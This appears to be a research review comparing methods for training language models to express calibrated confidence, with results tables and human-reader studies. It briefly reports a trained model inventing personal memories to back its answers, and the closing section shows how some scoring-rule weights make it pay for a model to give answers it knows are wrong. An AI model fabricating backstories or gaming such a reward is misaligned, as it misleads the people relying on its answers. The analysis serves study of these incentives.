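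| | correctness-only | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 5.3% |
| | listener-aware | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.6% |

The next table averages these results and adds each model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Starting models | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Accuracy when answering | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three base models | none | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 9% |
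| | correctness-only | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 10% |
| | listener-aware | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 31% |
| three chat models | none | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 6% |
| | correctness-only | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 7% |
| | listener-aware | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 14% |

For the base models, correctness-only training raised AUROC by 7 points and precision by 12, and left ECE unchanged. Listener-aware training raised AUROC by 21 points and precision by 18, and lowered ECE by 8.

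The 12-point gain in precision looks as if the listener had become better at choosing which answers to accept. But a reader who accepts every answer has a precision equal to the model's accuracy when it answers. For the base models after correctness-only training, that accuracy was 0.68, the same as the listener's precision. The listener's choices therefore added nothing on average, and the gain came from the models being right more often. After listener-aware training, the listener's precision was 11 points above the models' accuracy, so the way those models phrased their answers did help it choose. (This comparison assumes that the listener rejected abstentions.)

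The AUROC gains are harder to interpret because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left abstentions out of ECE but don't mention doing so for AUROC. If they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, abstentions made up about three-fifths of the listener-aware 70B base model's wrong answers. Abstentions are easy to reject, so some of the rise in AUROC could then come from the model abstaining more. Abstention can't explain the whole rise, because the gap between precision and accuracy also appears among the answers the models did give.

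Prompting the models to include a confidence score in their answers, with no extra training, gave better discrimination than correctness-only training. With this prompt, from Tian and colleagues (2023), the listener's AUROC was 0.70 for Mistral-7B, 0.66 for Llama3-8B and 0.69 for Llama3-70B. The listener's precision was not always better, and was only 0.45 for Mistral-7B.

### More caution for right and wrong answers alike

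For the base version of Mistral-7B, the researchers also counted the listener's decisions. The last two columns below give the total score for a reader who accepts the answers the listener accepts, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing either 1 or 4 points for each wrong one.

| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total if an error costs 1 | Total if an error costs 4 |
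|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 250 | 115 | +120 | −630 |
| correctness-only | 258 | 139 | 286 | +120 | −296 |
| listener-aware | 252 | 109 | 173 | +144 | −182 |

Correctness-only training cut the number of wrong answers the listener accepted by 45%, but more than doubled the number of right answers it rejected. The listener had become more reluctant to accept any answer, so the 45% drop overstates any improvement in conveyed confidence. A reader who loses 1 point per error had the same total score as before. A reader who loses 4 points per error scored higher than before, but would have scored higher still by accepting no answers from any of the three models.

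Listener-aware training reduced wrong acceptances by 57% and raised wrong rejections by 50%. (The paper's text puts the second figure at 34%, which doesn't match its own counts. The counts also differ somewhat from the rates in the main results. They imply that the untrained model gave about 485 right answers, for example, where the reported accuracy implies 550.)

The same loss of conveyed confidence is clearer in the chat models. Correctness-only training left their average AUROC and precision roughly unchanged but cut ECE by 7 points. Average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.47, meaning that the listener rejected more than half of the correct answers after training.

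A lower ECE can still leave a reader worse off, as with the 70B chat model. Correctness-only training improved its ECE from 0.21 to 0.15. But based on the reported rates, the listener would accept about 26 right and 11 wrong answers per 100 questions after training, compared with 73 right and 23 wrong before. A reader who gains 1 point for each right answer accepted and loses 1 for each wrong one would therefore go from about 50 points to about 16. With listener-aware training, the reader would get about 47 points, so neither method improved on the original chat model for this reader.

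These results are the opposite of those from reinforcement learning, where correctness-only training usually pushed stated confidence closer to 100%. The difference may come from the training responses. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses, whereas the Llama chat models here learned from responses by the base version of Mistral-7B, which sounded less sure than the Llama models did. Training on preferences among those responses could make a Llama model sound more like Mistral, even though no preference depended on confidence. Training each model on its own responses would test this explanation.

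Correctness-only training worked much better on Llama3-8B chat. It did about as well as listener-aware training on AUROC (0.71 against 0.72), ECE (0.11 against 0.12) and precision (0.70 for both). The listener's precision was 10 points above the model's accuracy, so the phrasing helped the listener tell correct answers from wrong ones. Only recall was much worse, at 0.56 against 0.83. AUROC and precision varied little across the three training runs, so the result was probably not a fluke of one run, but the other two chat models showed no similar result.

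With the base version of Llama3-8B, recall varied widely between runs after correctness-only training, averaging 0.64 with a standard error of 0.19. After listener-aware training, the standard error was below 0.01. The correctness-only preferences do not specify how confident answers should be, which might explain the variation, but three runs are too few to establish this.

### Accuracy and abstention

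Correctness-only training raised the base models' accuracy on all questions from 54% to 61% on average. Listener-aware training lowered it to 43%, mostly because the models abstained more.

The strongest evidence for correctness-only training comes from the 70B base model. After this training, the model was right on 78% of the questions it answered, compared with 69% after listener-aware training and 66% before either kind of training.

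| Llama3-70B base, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| Correctness-only | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| Listener-aware | 46 | 21 | 33 |

The correctness-only model is better for a reader who believes every answer, because it gives 22 more right answers than the listener-aware model and about the same number of wrong ones. The listener-aware model is more useful to a reader who pays attention to how sure it sounds and for whom errors are serious. With a penalty of 4 points per error, a reader who follows the listener would gain about 4 points per 100 questions with the listener-aware model and lose about 3 with the correctness-only one.

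Correctness-only training lowered accuracy on all questions from 62% to 54% for Llama3-8B chat and from 74% to 71% for the 70B version, but raised it from 43% to 46% for Mistral-7B chat. The stronger models may have had little to gain from a weaker model's correct answers. According to the paper's text, listener-aware training improved accuracy in the Llama chat models, but the paper's results show small declines, to 57% for the 8B model and 73% for the 70B model.

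The paper's text also gives average abstention rates that don't match its results for individual models. The text says that correctness-only training raises the base models' abstention rate by 3 points on average, and that listener-aware training brings it to 26.9%. Averaging the rates reported for each model instead gives a rise of about 1 point with correctness-only training and a rate of 31% with listener-aware training. One of those reported rates, 0.8% for the untrained Mistral-7B base model, also looks wrong. The model was right on 55% of all questions and 59% of those it answered, which implies that it abstained on 5% to 8% of them. Correctness-only training may therefore have made this model abstain only slightly more.

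Abstention rises sharply after listener-aware training whichever of these figures is used, which is surprising because the training data contained no abstentions. The models seem to have generalized from hedging wrong answers to giving no answer at all.

The listener-aware models also tended to abstain on questions that the original models were more likely to get wrong. The original models had correctly answered 33% of these questions for Mistral-7B, 36% for Llama3-8B and 47% for Llama3-70B, compared with 56% to 64% of the other questions. The researchers then had the original Mistral model answer 200 questions 40 times each. Its answers varied more on the 100 questions that the listener-aware version had declined than on the 100 it had answered, so the listener-aware version was abstaining where the original was uncertain.

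### Questions that invite a false answer

The researchers also tested the base version of Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Other language models, finetuned as judges, scored how truthful and how informative its responses were.

| Training | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| correctness-only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| listener-aware | 0.55 | 0.90 |

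A model can avoid false statements by not answering, so informativeness matters too, and "I don't know" generally scores zero on it. Informativeness fell by 9 points with listener-aware training, so extra abstention can explain only about 9 of the 28 points gained in truthfulness. With correctness-only training, extra abstention can explain about 2 of the 12 points gained.

The effects of correctness-only training on trivia carried over to quite different questions. But the judges scored only whether responses were truthful, not whether a reader could have picked out the false ones.

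### The grader was also the teacher

The comparison favors listener-aware training in one important way, because the same Mistral-7B listener helped choose the preferences for that training and then graded the result. A model trained this way could learn phrases that this listener happens to reject, whether or not other readers would take them as signs of doubt. The correctness-only model could not learn the listener's habits from its preferences.

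A different listener would give a fairer test, and the researchers partly tried this by using Llama3-8B as the listener when training Mistral-7B. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65 and precision from 0.69 to 0.62, while ECE improved from 0.12 to 0.06. Correctness-only training had given an AUROC of 0.58, a precision of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.16. Listener-aware training therefore still did better on AUROC and ECE, but it lost its advantage in precision and had lower recall (0.45 against 0.52).

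It is unclear whether Mistral or Llama graded the model in this test. If Mistral did, the result is a useful check, because the model had not trained on Mistral's judgments. If Llama did, the scores are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers conclude that the method is robust to the choice of listener. This seems fair when the method is compared with the untrained model, but its advantage over correctness-only training is much less certain.

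### The trial with people

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also ran a trial with human readers. They used 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which the base version of Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and for each collected an answer from the base model and one from its listener-aware version. They chose the questions to cover the full range of the simulated listener's scores, so the results don't show how often people would accept answers in ordinary use.

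Five workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the answers. The instructions described a trivia game in which a teammate gave the answers. They said that accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one scored 1 point, accepting a wrong one lost 1 point, and rejecting a right one lost half a point. Pay did not depend on the score. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues dropped the answers to questions that a worker could already answer, which left 79 answers from the base model and 78 from the listener-aware one.

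| Model | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| listener-aware | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 | 33.5 |

People accepted 84% of the base model's right answers and 76% of its wrong ones, so its phrasing gave them little help in telling the two apart. With the listener-aware model, they accepted 81% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. The drop in accepted wrong answers, from 32 to 17, was statistically significant.

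Different workers judged the two models' answers, and with only five workers, one unusually strict person could have affected the result. But a strict worker would probably have rejected more right answers too, and acceptance of right answers hardly changed.

It is less clear how the listener-aware model helped. The researchers read 100 examples without knowing which model had written each one, and found that the listener-aware model hedged more and added fewer details when it was wrong. It also declined to answer several questions, and anyone would reject "I don't know" as an answer. The trial doesn't show how many of the 24 rejections were of "I don't know" responses and how many came from people noticing doubt in an actual answer.

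The trial also did not test the correctness-only model. In the simulation with the same Mistral model, correctness-only training reduced wrong acceptances from 250 to 139, about four-fifths of the reduction from listener-aware training, which lowered them to 109. People might also have accepted fewer wrong answers from the correctness-only model, and they might have rejected many more of its right ones, as the simulated listener did. Including that model in the trial would have shown whether the benefit to people came from training with a listener or from preference tuning in general.

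The researchers acknowledge that the listener-aware model sometimes stressed how easy a question was, which users may find rude. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." It also continued to invent personal memories to support its answers, because its training penalized misplaced confidence but not false backstories. The researchers also note that their ranking may not suit every use, since some readers would rather risk an error than miss a correct answer.

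### Later tests

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained the listener-aware method on newer models to compare it with their own. They trained three chat models on HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets. The models stated their confidence as a percentage or as "high", "medium" or "low", and no simulated listener took part in the grading.

| Starting model | AUROC, percentages: before | after | ECE, percentages: before | after | AUROC, words: before | after | Accuracy: before | after |
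|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 57% | 56% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 54% | 49% |

AUROC rose by 3 to 6 points when models stated their confidence as percentages, compared with an average gain of 13 points for chat models in the original experiment. When models stated their confidence in words, AUROC fell for two of the three. Listener-aware training therefore seems to improve stated confidence less than it improves the impression made on its own simulated listener. This is partly expected, because the method trains the phrasing of a whole response and this test used only a rating.

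Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell sharply, from 74% to 54%. Some of the drop may come from abstentions counted as errors, but Li and colleagues don't report those separately. They also didn't include a correctness-only model in their comparison, so their results can't show which of the two methods works better on newer models.

Another difficulty is that one listener stands in for every reader. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a statement conveys as a Beta distribution across readers, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the average confidence readers take from the statement, and a larger $\alpha+\beta$ means they agree more closely.

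The spread in readers' interpretations matters because each reader decides separately. Suppose two responses both convey 70% confidence on average. Every reader takes the first to mean about 70%, but half take the second to mean 95% and the other half 45%. If each reader accepts anything above 66%, all of them accept the first response and only half accept the second. A listener that scores both responses 0.70 would treat them the same, and so would any training based on its decisions. Yeh and colleagues estimate the spread by having several language models score each statement, but people may disagree more than those models do, or about different phrases.

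## How human readers use a model's confidence

A reader first judges how likely a model's answer is to be right, then accepts, rejects or checks it. The simulated listener did both in a fixed way, but people interpret the same words differently and have different options when they doubt an answer.

### Calibrated for whom?

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts that reader makes from its text are calibrated. Formally, the reader is a function $f$ that turns a question $x$ and the model's text $z$ into a forecast $f(x,z)$, which gives a probability to each possible answer. The simplest of their three versions of the definition looks only at the answer the reader thinks most likely:

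$$\Pr\big(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{reader gives it probability } \beta\big) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta$$

The strictest version requires the reader's whole forecast to match the frequencies, including the probabilities of the less likely answers.

To see how much depends on the reader, suppose a model gives 100 answers. It writes "I'm fairly sure" before 50 of them, which are right 70% of the time, and "possibly" before the other 50, which are right 30% of the time. Three readers each gain 1 point for accepting a right answer and lose 1 for accepting a wrong one, so they accept any answer they think is more than 50% likely to be right.

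| Reader | "Fairly sure" taken as | "Possibly" taken as | Reader's ECE | Reader's AUROC | Reader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads the phrases as the model uses them | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.70 | +20 |
| reads both phrases as stronger | 90% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 |
| ignores the phrases | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model is calibrated for the first and third readers, but not for the second, who accepts everything. The third reader gets nothing out of the confidence phrases and would score 0 by either accepting or rejecting everything. Linguistic calibration, like ordinary calibration, can therefore hold even when the model's confidence is of no use to the reader.

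### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that leave readers with calibrated forecasts. They turned questions from TriviaQA into open-ended requests. For example, a question about which classic book has a boy hiding among apples on a ship became a request for a paragraph about that book.

The first stage taught Llama to express confidence. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from Llama and had Claude 2 summarize them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give that title about 75% confidence. The researchers then finetuned Llama on the summaries.

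The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reader inside the reward. Having people or a large model read every paragraph would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a cheap surrogate reader made of two smaller models. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers to the question, and the other gives each answer a probability. Both learned from forecasts by Claude, which had instructions to ignore its own knowledge of the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the true answer $y$:

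$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

The full objective also penalizes drift from the first-stage model and probabilities that don't add up to 1. Like the Brier score, the logarithm is a proper scoring rule. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A paragraph that leads the reader to those probabilities earns −0.67 on average. A paragraph that flatly asserts A earns 0 when A is right and about −9.2 when it is wrong (the researchers cap the loss there), for an average of −3.7.

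On average, this reward penalizes convincing detail around an accurate "60%", whereas a Brier score on the model's stated number does not. But training uses a surrogate reader, so this works only for cues that the surrogate and real readers interpret the same way.

### A correctness-only model in front of readers

The main comparison model, "Factuality RL", was rewarded only for writing paragraphs that contain the right answer. A separate reward model predicted whether a paragraph did. It was trained on labels from Claude, which could see the answer key. Factuality RL started from a model trained on ordinary paragraphs without confidence statements. The researchers trained Factuality RL and the model it was compared with on the same 40,000 questions, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

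In the table, "stage 1" is the model trained on the summaries, and "stage 2" is the same model after reinforcement learning on the reader's forecasts.

| Test | Accuracy: correctness-only | Accuracy: stage 1 | Accuracy: stage 2 | Reader ECE: correctness-only | Reader ECE: stage 1 | Reader ECE: stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
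| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% | 62.5% | 65.7% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 54.9% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 38.5% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On the question-answering tests, the correctness-only model was about as accurate as the model trained on forecasts, but its readers were far worse calibrated. Correctness training slightly raised the starting model's accuracy on TriviaQA, from 61.2% to 63.3%, and lowered the simulated reader's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.388 to 0.367. The two changes are the same size because the researchers set the simulated reader's confidence in this model to 100% on every question, which makes ECE equal to the error rate.

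The assumption that readers fully trust what the model writes fits the people in Band and colleagues' experiment. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.404 and the error rate was 40.4%, so their average confidence must have been close to 100%. Band and colleagues instead cite a correlation of 0.993 between people's confidence and the fixed value of 1, but an ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined, so the match between ECE and error rate is better evidence. A reader who accepted every answer, gaining 1 point for each correct one and losing 4 for each error, would be down about 102 points after 100 questions.

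The human readers differed from typical users. The researchers told them to ignore their background knowledge and interpret the paragraphs literally, and gave them examples that used numerical confidence. Of 117 workers who took a short qualifying test, 32 passed, and the best 15 on an hour-long second test went on to the main task. The researchers later dropped five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The remaining readers could also see the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's main answer was right. The study therefore shows what the text conveys to a careful, literal reader. Someone who is in a hurry or has their own opinions could form a different belief.

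The biography test is the furthest from the training task. The models wrote biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, and Claude split each biography into claims and assigned a confidence to each. Where the confidence was expressed in words, Claude used a list of typical human interpretations, such as 75% for "likely" and 30% for "possible". Readers of the correctness-only biographies would have been overconfident by 60 points on average. Band and colleagues acknowledge that part of the other models' advantage in accuracy comes from vaguer claims. For example, "He worked for several racing teams" is easier to get right than a list of the teams and dates, but it is less informative.

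A much larger model did not necessarily leave readers better calibrated. GPT-4 answered 78% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but the simulated reader's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, twice as high as with the 7-billion-parameter model trained on forecasts. Asking GPT-4 to express its uncertainty as probabilities lowered the ECE only to 0.21. With eight example summaries in the prompt, it fell to 0.12.

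On TriviaQA, most of the improvement was already present after stage 1, before any reward for the reader's forecast. The correctness-only model did not go through that stage, so the experiment varies both whether the model learned to write confidence statements and what the reward measured. Band and colleagues didn't train a third model that started from stage 1 and was then rewarded only for correct answers. Such a model would separate the two effects and directly test whether correctness-only training erodes informative hedges that a model already has.

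### Readers take silence for certainty

Those readers were nearly certain after reading paragraphs without confidence statements, and people who aren't told to read literally react in much the same way. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to hard questions about capital cities, such as "I think it's", with the answer itself cut off. For each of 106 questions, people chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after either an expression of certainty or a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time after an expression of doubt.

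Correctness-only training could make a model mislead people just by removing its hedges, because plain statements convey about as much confidence as explicit assurances like "I'm certain." Counting confident phrases in the model's output would not detect this change.

### How hedges help even when they carry no information

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they liked. Most participants also saw an AI search engine's answer to each question, with links, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four and wrong on four. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose at random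 which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right.

| Participants saw | Final answer agreed with the AI | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| no AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced readers' agreement with the model and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant.

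Random hedges made people more accurate because people who doubted an answer could check it. More people reported doing their own internet search after a first-person hedge (34%) than after an answer without one (23%). Searching was likely to help, since the group with no AI, almost all of whom searched for themselves, did better than an AI that was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis shows what each hedge did to the accuracy of people's final answers.

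| Type of hedge | AI right: no hedge | AI right: hedge | AI wrong: no hedge | AI wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-person | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

A hedge made readers somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, but improved their accuracy by more when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same with a more accurate AI, first-person hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones above about 57%. In most current uses a model is more accurate than that, so its hedges have to fall mainly on its wrong answers to help readers.

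Even the hedged wrong answers misled about half the participants. People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system again (2.9 on a 5-point scale, against 3.3 without hedges), which gives companies a commercial reason to prefer a model that sounds sure.

### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's own information about its reliability reaches people. In their experiments, 301 participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

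| Model and questions | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' default explanations left out most of the information about how confident the models were. Adding "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" moved people's estimates in the expected direction. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't improve their judgment. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a confidence phrase, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

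Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its token probabilities by keeping only participants' estimates from cases where the phrase they saw fit the model's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved, which suggests that correctness-only training might leave a model with information that better wording could convey.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could tell more easily which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know what to answer instead. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had to choose an option using only what they knew, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web. Reliable confidence is more useful to a reader who can check the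 answer, ask someone else or leave the question alone.

### Would a perfectly calibrated number be enough?

If a developer could attach a percentage to every answer that was exactly right in the long run, the case for giving users only that number would be that it leaves less room for interpretation than words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people consider words more natural but numbers more precise. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough to support standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Phrases outside such a short list are harder to interpret consistently, a problem that numbers avoid.

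Band and colleagues' results give this view some support, because their model mostly wrote percentages and its human readers were fairly well calibrated. But even with percentages and carefully selected readers, people's confidence correlated with Claude's at only 0.63 for this model. Pairs of people agreed more closely, at 0.89, so some of the disagreement probably came from Claude.

A model's confidence score may have little effect on people's decisions, or an unexpected one, when they aren't told to read it literally. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the argument, or words highlighted according to their token probabilities.

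A percentage for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. Percentages for each step did the same and also made people less likely to search the web or follow links, perhaps because they read the uncertainty display instead of checking. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

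The researchers deliberately kept the flaws of current methods in these numbers, including high confidence in wrong answers, so people who gave the percentages little weight may have been right. The study doesn't rule out that a truly calibrated percentage would help, but it does show that more detail about uncertainty can reduce checking, which is a risk however accurate the detail is. Xu and colleagues (2025), cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), found that people trusted a system more when it gave medium uncertainty values. Perhaps admitting some doubt makes a system seem honest, and readers then believe the answer more than the number warrants.

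The text around a calibrated number may also affect how readers interpret it. If length alone raises readers' confidence, they may take "60%" followed by four fluent paragraphs as a sign of greater certainty than "60%" alone. No study covered here varied the length of an explanation while keeping the percentage fixed, which would be a simple way to measure the effect.

### Learning a model's habits

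When a model's stated confidence is badly calibrated, readers can learn to correct for it. By Band and colleagues' definition, the model can then be linguistically calibrated for those readers.

Zhou and colleagues tested this learning with a 50-round game. In each round, players saw an answer with an expression of certainty or doubt, chose whether to rely on it, and then found out whether they had been right. They earned 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and got 0 for looking the answer up. Each version of the game had 25 new players.

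When certainty always accompanied right answers and doubt always accompanied wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they hardly made mistakes. No realistic model would give a signal this easy to use. In a second version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain. Players made the correct choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the next 30, even though the signal was now perfect. In a third version, five early answers were right but sounded doubtful. Players did worse in the early rounds, at 66%, but later recovered to 98%.

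In the second version, players who couldn't tell which confident answers were right did best by relying on all of them, because each one gained them 0.32 points on average under the game's scoring. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless describe the players as overreliant, because they relied on 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right. The slow recovery is more troubling because it suggests that early overconfidence can make a model's later, better signals less useful, although groups of 25 are small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to filter out careless ones.

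Players in the game learned the correct answer after every round, which rarely happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had such feedback with people who didn't. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the assistant had gained or lost.

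| Feedback after each conversation | Persuaded by an assistant with a perfect record | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 67% | 21% |
| no | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they became wary of the bad assistant within four conversations. Without feedback, they didn't reliably distinguish it from the other assistant. People began with high trust, which fell only when they saw evidence of errors. The assistants were trying to persuade, and intuition often fails on the questions they discussed, so people might notice errors sooner in a field they know, though they would also have less need of the model's confidence there.

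Learning from feedback also can't restore information missing from the text. A reader who learned that the correctness-only model of Band and colleagues is right 60% of the time could reduce an ECE of 0.40 to zero, but still wouldn't know which answers to accept.

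## What can be added: scoring rules, error penalties and separate estimators

Readers can't judge how reliable an answer is from text that contains no signal of it. Developers have tried to add that signal by scoring the confidence a model states, penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions, and training a separate estimator to judge the finished model's answers.

### Scoring the stated confidence

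Damani and colleagues add a Brier score to the correctness reward. If the model states confidence $c$ and the outcome $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 95% confidence gives an average reward of −0.33 and stating 30% gives 0.09, while correctness-only training gives 0.30 in both cases. For any answer, the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating $c = p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model is still rewarded for accuracy. Switching to an answer with a 60% chance of being right would raise the average reward of a model that states $c = p$ from 0.09 to 0.36.

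However, the same improvement in accuracy earns more reward when accuracy is already high. If a model reports its confidence honestly, raising its chance of answering a question correctly from 10% to 20% increases its expected reward by 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% increases it by 0.17. Under correctness-only training, the increase is 0.10 in both cases.

Damani and colleagues trained four pairs of models, one of each pair with this reward and the other for correctness alone.

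| Model and test | Accuracy: correctness-only | Accuracy: calibration reward | ECE: correctness-only | ECE: calibration reward | AUROC: calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| same model, new datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| same model, new datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
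| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| same model, new datasets | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| same model, new datasets | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

On HotpotQA, the reward cut Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The prompt also asked the model to list its doubts before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the list, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

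An ECE of 0.03 makes the model sound better than it is. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's confidence therefore helps only modestly to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model was also still badly calibrated on new datasets.

The reward ignores the list of doubts, just as it ignores any other text that could change what a reader concludes.

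### When a scoring rule pays for deliberate errors

The weight on the Brier score matters. With weight $k$, an honest model's expected reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

At $k = 1$ this is $p^2$. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The model would then do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. The logarithmic score has unbounded penalties, so no finite correctness reward is enough for every $p$. According to Tan and colleagues, when the logarithmic score has the same weight as correctness, an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if $p$ is above about 65%.

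Qwen 2.5 3B was trained with both kinds of reward. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed.

| Relevant sources included | Correctness-only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 63% | 63% | 53% | 20% |
| one | 43% | 42% | 23% | 6% |
| neither | 21% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

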